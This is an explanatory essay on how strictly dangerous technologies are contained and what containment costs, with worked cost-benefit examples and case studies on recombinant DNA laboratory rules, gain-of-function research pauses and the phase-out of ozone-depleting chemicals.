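# Containing Dangerous Technologies: How Strict Measures Are and What They Cost

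## What containing a technology means and how its costs are counted

Containing a technology means limiting who can develop, hold or use it, to prevent large-scale harm. Governments do most of this through laws, treaties and inspections, but companies also hold back their own products, and scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back their own experiments. The technologies include nuclear weapons and reactors, genetic engineering, chemicals that thin the ozone layer and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Nearly all of them are useful to somebody, so containment means losing some of their benefits, and most arguments about it are over whether a particular measure is worth that loss.

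Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, made containment the central idea of a book. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (Suleyman, 2025) defines it as an overarching power to control and limit technologies and, "if need be, close down" the worst of them, whether they are still in the laboratory or already in use. Suleyman wants this power because inventors quickly lose control of what they release. The makers of refrigerators, for example, never intended to make a hole in the ozone layer. Suleyman's November 2025 essay for Microsoft AI, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, uses "contain" more narrowly to mean keeping a self-improving AI system within bounds, which is a separate problem. Containment in the broad sense concerns what people may do, and a government can try it on a virus or a refrigerant as well as on a computer program.

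### The levels of severity

Measures differ in severity, meaning how much otherwise permitted activity they stop or supervise. The mildest is disclosure, which requires developers to report what they are making and what their tests found, but doesn't require anyone to stop. Screening adds a check on particular orders, customers or payments. The United States did something similar with online gambling in 2006. Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development* that Congress did not outlaw the gambling but barred banks and card companies from processing payments to the sites, which kept a market aimed at Americans from growing. Under licensing, anyone carrying on the activity needs a permit and must meet its conditions. Restricted access is stricter still, since only a chosen few may have the technology. Secrecy orders on American patents work this way, and so do the controls that keep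 most countries from obtaining nuclear materials and key components.

A moratorium is a temporary stop, voluntary or legal, while people study the risks. A prohibition is a stop with no planned end, such as the 1995 United Nations protocol against blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before any army had used such weapons in battle. The last measures, surveillance and force, are meant for people who might not comply. Surveillance means watching everyone who could carry out the activity, though the great majority don't want to. Force means seizure, sabotage or bombing.

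The order is only rough, because banning one weapon that few armies want stops less activity than requiring a licence for every biology laboratory would.

A measure's effectiveness is the share of the original risk it removes, and severe measures are not always effective. Sandberg's survey of past bans found none that was completely effective, but it suggests that bans work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, which largely failed because code is so easy to copy and send.

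### Three kinds of cost

The most visible cost of a measure is its compliance cost, which is what it takes to carry out, check and enforce the measure. A rule on gas turbines that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in January 2026 will cost industry about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution’s health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*.

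Forgone benefit is the value of the products, research or growth that a measure prevents or delays. Sandberg gives the example of bans on recreational drugs, which drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs while illegal production and use stayed widespread. Research on psychedelics is only now recovering.

Social cost covers losses that have no market price, such as lost privacy, freedom, or trust, and deaths that the measure itself causes. After the reactor failures at Fukushima in 2011, the authorities evacuated the surrounding towns. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts projected deaths from radiation at about zero and deaths from the disruption of the evacuation at roughly fifty, all among ill or elderly people.

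Compliance costs are the easiest to count because they appear in somebody's accounts, but an analyst who counts only what is easy will get a lopsided answer. For the turbine rule, for example, the EPA put a dollar figure on industry's costs and none on the health benefits of cleaner air. Its stated reason, quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), was that earlier estimates gave the public "false precision and confidence". Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that cost estimates are uncertain too, and that the agency gave that uncertainty six lines. The omitted benefits can be large. For a 2024 standard on fine soot, the EPA had estimated as much as $77 of health benefits for every dollar spent. People who favour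 strict measures can make the opposite mistake by overlooking forgone benefits, such as medicines that were never invented, because these don't appear in anyone's accounts.

Comparing deaths with dollars requires the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. It is not the price of any particular person. If people will pay a certain sum to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the value of a statistical life is about a thousand times that sum, as explained in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current American figure at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. At that value, if a thousand people each face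 a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, removing the risk prevents one death on average and is worth $14,200 to each person, or $14.2 million in total.

### The basic calculation

Once every cost and every harm is in dollars, choosing a level of severity is a matter of arithmetic. For each level, add what the measure costs, in all three senses, to the harm that remains likely in spite of it:

total cost = cost of the measure + (remaining yearly risk × damage)

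The level chosen is then the one with the smallest total cost. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating 2018) gives the version familiar from accident law, which is to minimise the combined cost of preventing accidents and of suffering those that still happen.

The table compares three possible measures for a hypothetical technology with a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. It gives the yearly total for each measure, first if the disaster does $10 trillion of damage and then if it does $100 trillion.

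| Level | Cost of the measure | Risk removed | Total, $10 trillion disaster | Total, $100 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 0% | $100bn | $1,000bn |
| Screening | $1bn | 40% | $61bn | $601bn |
| Licensing | $10bn | 70% | $40bn | $310bn |
| Ban | $80bn | 90% | $90bn | $180bn |

Licensing is best against the smaller disaster and the ban against the larger one. At the American value of a statistical life, $10 trillion corresponds to about 700,000 deaths and $100 trillion to about seven million.

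In the $10 trillion case, the ban costs $80 billion and prevents $90 billion of expected harm. That makes it better than doing nothing, but it is still a poor choice because the real alternative is licensing. Screening costs $1 billion and prevents $40 billion of expected harm. Moving from screening to licensing costs another $9 billion and prevents another $30 billion. Moving from licensing to the ban costs another $70 billion and prevents only another $20 billion. Economists call the extra cost of each step its marginal cost, and this is the figure to compare with the extra safety the step provides.

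By the same reasoning, the best measure depends on how much damage is expected. If the risk is 1% a year, no measure is worth its cost when the damage is below $250 billion. Screening is best from there up to $3 trillion, licensing up to $35 trillion, and the ban above that. Two people who have a bad accident and a catastrophe in mind, respectively, can therefore want different measures even if they agree about how each one works and what it costs.

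So far every measure has reached the whole world. Suppose instead that the ban has a coverage of half, meaning that it reaches half of the world's relevant activity, while the milder measures keep their full coverage. The ban then removes 45% of the risk, and its total against the larger disaster is $630 billion, which is worse than screening. It would not come out ahead against even worse disasters, because it now costs more than licensing and removes less of the risk. The ban does worse here because it loses countries that would have accepted a licence. If all three measures reached only half the world, the ban would come out ahead again, at $630 billion against $660 billion for licensing and $801 billion for screening.

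Economists have done sums of this kind for AI, with real but shaky numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. To find how much to spend, Jones applies the marginal rule: keep spending until the next dollar buys less safety than it is worth. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is then the product of three numbers:

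- how far spending reduces the risk (1% more spending cuts it by 0.01%)
- the risk itself (1%)
- the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption (180)

The product is 1.8%, so spending close to 2% of GDP would be justified. Jones treats all three factors as cautious lower bounds, and the average across simulations of the full model is above 8%. The least supported part of the estimate is how far spending reduces the risk. Nobody has measured this for AI, and Jones offers the 0.01% figure only as plausible.

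Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether to build transformative AI at all. Their baseline assumes that it would raise economic growth to 30% a year, yet a planner acting for everyone's welfare would build it only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%. The case for such caution does not require much concern for the far future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

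### Two decision rules

Cost-benefit analysis, used as a decision rule, says to take each further step as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. Keating objects that this treats injury and death as just another expense, and adds up gains and losses across people as if they all fell on one person. Under such a rule, small savings for a factory's customers can justify the deaths of a few of its workers. American law often forbids that trade. Pesticide residues on food must be safe regardless of cost, and rules on workplace hazards require risks to be reduced as far as the industry can bear. The objection is serious for ordinary hazards, where some people profit and others suffer, but it has less force against a catastrophe that would kill both groups.

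The stronger objection is that, for the technologies people most want to contain, the probability in the formula may not exist. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for saying how likely each one is. In the invented example, suppose we know only that the yearly risk is between 0.1% and 10%. With $10 trillion of damage, screening is best at the bottom of that range and the ban is best at the top. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that a known range is sometimes enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it. Without usable bounds, the method can't be applied. For frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, the problem may be worse, because according to *Dark Speculation*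 (2025), nobody can even list all the possible events, let alone give them odds. Leigh accepts that probabilities are often missing but would keep the analysis anyway, as a disciplined way to consider the size of the loss.

The precautionary principle is the main rival. Its weak form allows regulators to act against serious or irreversible threats before there is proof, which is hard to dispute. Its strong form also covers lesser threats and requires whoever creates a risk to prove that the activity is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. Nuclear power shows the problem. Parson cites a projection of about 4,000 cancer deaths from the Chernobyl accident, and an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone.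 A regulator who must forbid anything that might kill would have to forbid both the reactor and the coal plant that would replace it, but the resulting blackout could also kill people. In practice, people apply the principle to the risks they have noticed, which differ from country to country.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has offered a narrower version, which Sunstein's 2024 article sets out. Suppose one gamble pays $100 or gets you shot, and another pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second is the better choice because its worst outcome is milder. Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends this rule only when there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the possible gains, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the threat is realistic. These conditions avoid the paralysis, but they also mean the rule applies to fewer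 cases. A blinding laser meets them, since hardly anyone hopes to gain from it, but a technology that might also cure diseases or make whole countries rich does not, because giving up such gains is a great loss.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Whichever rule a government follows, it needs to know something about the danger, and that knowledge usually comes late. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this as a dilemma. A young technology is cheap to control because few people's money or jobs depend on it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies and customers rely on the technology and will fight to keep it. In the invented example, if the ban had cost $8 billion in the early years, its total would have been $18 billion, well below the total for licensing even with the smaller disaster. But nobody could have supplied the 1% or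 $10 trillion figures that early.

One response is to wait and learn. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision while they gather data, but notes that delay has costs. The office replaced that version in November 2023 and returned to it in 2025, as *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) records. A moratorium keeps a technology easy to control while research continues, but it also prevents researchers from observing the many effects that appear only when people use the technology on a large scale.

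Parson thinks the dilemma is real but less strict than Collingridge claimed. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways. A novel engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators can foresee much of the damage. Reactors and airliners are harder to analyse, but a small number of competent organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection. Control is hardest when a technology causes harm in a new way or has broad, ill-defined capabilities.

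Regulation can work even when it starts late. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone required them to cut emissions, and the rules did eventually catch up. Parson counts this as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible loss in the meantime. People fear a sudden and irreversible loss from the most dangerous technologies.

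## Graded laboratory rules for recombinant DNA and risky virus research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s, when only a few laboratories had the technique. Stopping it would have been easy, but nobody knew whether it was dangerous, which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. The biologists paused some experiments for a few months, then replaced the pause with graded rules that require riskier experiments to be done in laboratories with stricter precautions. They also called this containment, by which they meant only keeping an organism inside the building.

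### The moratorium and Asilomar

Much of the worry began with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, who planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. If the altered bacterium got out, it might conceivably carry tumour genes into people. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that most researchers doing such work were biochemists, who had less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists. In 1974 Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* calling for a voluntary moratorium. *A Controversy On Tape* traces the letter to a conference the year before, where participants decided to take their doubts to the public. The moratorium covered only a few kinds of experiment and had no legal force, but there is no record of anyone breaking it.

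Some biologists thought that caution was already getting too expensive. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned a 1973 meeting that safety precautions would "inevitably reduce the number of grants available" and delay the control of cancer. Black thought that researchers should accept some risk for that goal, even if five or ten people died. At the American value of a statistical life, ten deaths come to $142 million, far less than a cure for cancer would be worth, so the risk is justified as long as ten deaths are the worst that can happen. Berg and the other signatories feared a bacterium that would multiply and spread, a risk that nobody could quantify.

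Researchers couldn't get the figure from a moratorium either. *Trust in Science* quotes the biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could find out the real danger without experimenting and therefore taking at least a little risk. Graded rules addressed this problem by letting researchers do the less worrying experiments first, behind heavy safeguards, and learn from them.

Scientists met with lawyers, physicians and journalists at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to make containment part of the design of every experiment and to match its strength as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The estimates would be partly guesswork. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the participants expected to revise them as knowledge grew.

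*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised the Asilomar meeting, whereas governments negotiated the treaty against biological weapons that took effect a month later. The scientists' rules still spread to other countries. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' body, helped shape guidelines in both Western Europe and the United States.

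### What the levels require

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, ranging from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory, and further levels of biological containment based on how weak the host organism was. Most researchers used a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and no longer did well in the human gut. For riskier genes, they needed a strain that geneticists had weakened further, so that no more than about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

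A laboratory could use less strict physical containment if it used a better-tested strain. To copy DNA from monkeys or humans, it needed either P4 with a weakened strain, or P3 with a strain whose weakness scientists had also confirmed in living animals. NIH forbade a few experiments, such as those with genes for the most potent toxins.

The physical levels were the forerunners of today's biosafety levels. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds its own.

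| Biosafety level | Typical organisms | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't make healthy adults ill | Handwashing, surfaces that are easy to clean, no eating or drinking |
| 2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, and ventilated cabinets for any work that makes splashes or spray |
| 3 | Microbes that cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis | Cabinets for all open work, double doors, and air that flows inward from the corridor |
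| 4 | Deadly microbes that often have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, an isolated zone, showers on exit, and treatment of all air and waste |

### What the levels cost

A level 2 laboratory is an ordinary biology laboratory with some extra equipment, such as a safety cabinet, which costs on the order of $10,000. A level 3 laboratory needs its own ventilation system, which raises the price into the millions. In 2003 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, awarded $7 million to $21 million each for regional level 3 laboratories and about $120 million each for two national laboratories with level 4 space. The national buildings were also larger, so these figures exaggerate the difference between the levels. The grants didn't cover the full cost, and the national laboratory at Galveston, Texas,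 ended up costing about $174 million. A federal facility in Kansas where scientists can study infected cattle at level 4 cost $1.25 billion.

Running costs rise for the same reasons. The fans in a level 3 or level 4 laboratory must run day and night, engineers must regularly test the filters and seals, and staff need long training and medical checks. The owner pays for most of this even when little research is going on.

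### How well the levels work

Nobody has a good estimate of how much risk each step up in containment level removes. The best evidence comes from engineering tests, which show that a good filter stops more than 99.9% of fine spray. That matters a great deal if most laboratory infections come through the air unnoticed, as they may well do. By 1976 the microbiologist R. M. Pike had collected reports of nearly 4,000 laboratory infections, and he could connect fewer than a fifth of them to a known accident.

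But filters don't prevent human error. In the year after the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Taipei laboratory was at level 4. In Beijing, researchers had taken virus they wrongly believed was dead into a less secure laboratory. The infection spread outside and killed one researcher's mother.

Comparing infection counts between levels would be misleading because laboratories at the top levels handle the most dangerous organisms and follow different reporting rules. Under current American requirements, summarized by NIH (2026), laboratories at levels 3 and 4 must immediately report even a potential exposure, while level 2 laboratories must do so only for an overt one. Level 3 could therefore have a worse record than level 2 even if it were much safer.

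There is also no complete national count of high-security laboratories and their accidents, so no one can calculate national figures per laboratory or per accident. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly recommended that one agency assess the combined risk from all such laboratories, including private ones. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) notes that the government still hadn't acted on this recommendation as of December 2025.

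### Why the 1976 rules loosened

NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from the end of 1978, and by 1982 most recombinant DNA experiments needed only modest precautions or were exempt. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ, whatever genes it picked up by accident. NIH scientists then tested the original fear in a P4 laboratory and found that viral DNA inside bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. There were also no known illnesses that anyone could blame on recombinant DNA. This was limited evidence of safety, because strict rules would have prevented illnesses even if the technique were dangerous, but together with the experiments it made P3 and P4 hard to justify for routine work. Companies were also keen to make insulin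 and other drugs in bacteria, so keeping the strict rules would have meant giving up more and more benefits.

Critics objected more to who had set the rules than to how strict they were. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared Asilomar to arsonists forming their own fire brigade, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, so the discussion was about laboratory safety, and only scientists were equipped to lead it. NIH also funded the research it was policing.

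Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran something close to a test of this objection. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study the question. After several months the panel recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra conditions. The critics had a point about the process, but self-interest doesn't seem to have made the first rules too lax, and if anything they were too strict.

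NIH is revising the guidelines again. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), it proposes extending them from recombinant DNA to all laboratory biohazards, including natural germs, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". NIH also asks whether an assessment should start from the danger of the organism or from the biosafety level of the laboratory, so how to match safeguards to risk, as Asilomar called for, is still unsettled. The comment period closed in October 2026, and the draft was still pending in November.

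### The funding pause of 2014

Graded rules permit nearly any experiment if the laboratory is good enough. Gain-of-function research led many scientists to doubt this approach. The term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most such changes are uncontroversial. The dispute is over a small part of the research, in which scientists make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. They do this because germs also change in these ways naturally. A bird flu strain mutated and killed people in Hong Kong in 1997, and scientists who know which changes are dangerous might recognise the next such strain early.

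In 2011 two teams, under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked scientists with work under way to stop voluntarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). Kawaoka told Greenfieldboyce (2014) that his laboratory would start no new projects, and called the research important to protecting public health.

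The pause halted 21 projects at first, and NIH later let ten of them resume. The pause gave officials time to commission a study of risks and benefits and to decide which experiments needed extra scrutiny. As in 1975, a graded rule replaced the moratorium. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and added a further review for risky proposals, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.

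The new review was less strict than the pause, but it depended on funding agencies to identify which proposals to refer. In 2023 GAO found that the health department's policy didn't make clear how it judged proposals, and that gaps might let some risky work through without proper oversight. A broader policy followed in May 2024. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

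### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy had barely begun when President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research" in May 2025. NIH's *Implementation Update* then announced that the agency would accept no new applications for such work. In June NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, suspended the rest, and refused to consider exceptions.

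The U.S. government issued the permanent rules in July 2026 in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Federal agencies may not fund research at any biosafety level that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, a form of life that nobody has yet made.

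Research that could only potentially lead to one of these outcomes can still be funded after an independent review, which normally takes up to 90 days. The researcher must also submit a plan to change the experiment so that it doesn't produce the dangerous result, whereas the Asilomar rules usually required a better laboratory.

Scientists still make the first judgement about their own work. They must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal falls outside them. Scientists who make a false statement can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

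The line between what agencies must refuse and what they may review is unclear. It depends on whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome or "could potentially" lead to one. Officials justify the ban by saying that the benefits of some research can never outweigh the risks, yet a note to the definition tells reviewers to weigh the benefits for medicine. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, who thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, suspected that its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general.

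The 2025 suspension was still in place in late 2026. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research that the agency has already flagged stays on hold until NIH issues its own detailed requirements, which were due by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still described that research as paused.

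### What the pauses cost and what they bought

The 2025 suspension drew stronger complaints than the 2014 pause, mainly because it covered more kinds of germ. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) led a letter protesting against the suspension of dozens of grants, which it said would hold back treatments and diagnostic tests. Some of the suspended research was on tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, said the suspended studies had already passed peer review and existing safety rules, and that not all work on a germ makes it stronger. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the money should go into safer facilities and better training instead.

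No one has put a dollar value on this forgone benefit, and there is no agreement on its size even in non-monetary terms. GAO found that the contested research had taught scientists how germs infect people and spread, but there was no broad agreement that it had led directly to vaccines or drugs. GAO's search found only eleven relevant publications, including seven commentaries and two research articles.

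Defenders of the restrictions say they lower the chance of a man-made pandemic. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the prohibited work can endanger American lives. Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby had tried to estimate the risk in 2014. American level 3 laboratories working with the most dangerous germs had recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by the chance that one infected worker would start a wide outbreak, which they put at between 5% and 60%, and got a yearly risk of 0.01% to 0.1% for each laboratory doing such work on flu. A pandemic might kill from about 20 million to more than a billion people, so the expected toll was between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for every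 year that one laboratory did this work.

At $14.2 million a life, even the lower figure comes to $28 billion a year. A three-year pause at a single laboratory would prevent about $85 billion of expected harm, far more than any laboratory costs to build and run. Fouchier answered that average infection rates don't apply to a laboratory with extra safeguards and vaccinated staff, and calculated that such a laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in tens of billions of years. If he is right, a pause would prevent almost no harm. The two estimates are so far apart that they can justify either a ban or no new rule, and the accident records are too poor to show which is closer to the truth.

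The American rules bind only institutions that take federal money for life sciences, though they encourage others to follow them. A privately funded company, or a foreign laboratory supported by its own government, can legally do research that an American university can't. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such research at all American institutions would take a new law.

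## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that don't burn, aren't very toxic and hardly react with anything. Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so CFCs at first made refrigeration safer. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronics. Governments have since ended nearly all of these uses, which makes CFCs one of the few useful products under a near-total worldwide ban. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

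### How CFCs destroy ozone

Because CFCs are so stable, they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. In the simplest version of what follows, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from ozone and then loses it to another:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer leads to more skin cancer, more cataracts and damaged crops. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

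Ozone loss was worst over Antarctica, where British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer in 1985. The Ozone Secretariat explains that a ring of winter winds traps very cold air there, and clouds in that air speed up the destruction of ozone.

### From spray cans to a full phase-out

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. This first cut was the easiest and cost almost nothing, because hydrocarbons such as butane worked as well in most products and were cheaper. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, but most countries didn't, and demand for CFCs in cooling and foam kept growing. By the mid-1980s world production was back to roughly its 1974 level.

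The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required developed countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1998. The EPA estimated in 1988 that this would cost the United States about $21 billion up to 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from cancer deaths avoided. If no other country took part, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion. These figures largely explain why the Reagan administration, which was generally hostile to regulation, supported the treaty despite internal opposition. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead.

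The negotiators signed the treaty before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. Aircraft flown into the hole provided proof within weeks, and governments then tightened the limits quickly. The treaty's preamble had already named elimination as the ultimate aim. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990) keeps that aim and adds the needs of developing countries, but the bigger change was that governments set deadlines for elimination. According to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, an EPA summary, developed countries had to stop using CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and the halons in fire extinguishers by 2000, and developing countries by 2010. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments brought the developed countries' deadline for CFCs forward to the start of 1996. They also set limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), early substitutes that do less damage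 to ozone.

The next substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10–15% a year, largely because they were replacing the banned chemicals. That October, governments agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs too. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) estimates that this will avoid more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent emissions by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. By November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

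| Step | Cut required | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| US aerosol ban, 1978 | No CFCs in most spray cans | Little or nothing |
| Montreal, 1987 | CFCs down 50% by 1998 | $21bn for the United States up to 2075 |
| London, 1990, and Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs down 100%, first by 2000, then by 1996 | $27bn for the United States, in a 1999 EPA estimate of its whole phase-out programme |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs down 80–85%, by 2036 in most developed countries and by 2045 or 2047 in developing ones | $2.9bn–3.7bn in aid to developing countries for 2027–2035, including the end of HCFCs |

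The first three costs are for one country, and the last is only the aid that poorer countries need, so the table can't show whether Kigali is cheaper than Montreal. The two EPA totals are roughly comparable, although the agency discounted future costs more heavily in the later one. Phasing out CFCs completely seems to have cost about as much as the EPA had once expected halving them to cost.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

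Some forecasts were much higher. In *The High Cost Of Cool*, written before the 1996 deadline, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the cost for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years. Carmakers said in 1993 that doing without CFCs in air conditioners would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car. By 1997, estimates of the actual increase ranged from $40 to $400.

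Forecasts of the cost of cutting CFCs erred in both directions, although Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* (2015) describes a clear pattern of industry overestimating what rules will cost. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of the marginal cost of cutting CFCs in the United States with later estimates based on market prices. Prices can be used this way because, when supply is limited, they reflect what the last buyers will pay to avoid switching. Forecasts from May 1986 were far too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main chemicals in foam and cooling, but slightly too low for CFC-113, a cleaning solvent. Forecasts from August 1988, after governments had adopted the treaty, appear to have been too low.

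Regulators' cost forecasts for other rules have also been both too high and too low. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) found that forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 of 25 environmental and workplace rules and too low for six. The forecast was often too high because the rule cut less pollution than planned, in which case the forecast benefits were probably too high as well. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) adds that forecasts can exceed actual costs most of the time without being biased. If a rule has a 90% chance of costing $1 billion and a 10% chance of costing $20 billion, an unbiased forecast is the average, $2.9 billion, which will be too high nine times out of ten.

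The early forecasts for CFC-11 and CFC-12 were too high mainly because substitutes came sooner and cost less than expected. Foam makers switched to hydrocarbons or HCFCs, and carmakers redesigned their air conditioners around an HFC. Many electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water, or changed their soldering so that the boards no longer needed cleaning, and some of these firms saved money. Their savings are compatible with Hammitt's finding on CFC-113, because marginal cost depends on the users who find it hardest to switch.

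The method of regulation also kept costs down. The EPA gave each producer and importer allowances based on its 1986 business, reduced them on a schedule, and let companies trade them. Firms with a cheap alternative therefore gave up CFCs first, and the remaining supply went to those without one. Congress added a tax in 1990 so that producers wouldn't keep all the profit from the shortage. The 1996 deadline applied to new production and imports, so people could keep their old refrigerators and repair them with recycled CFCs.

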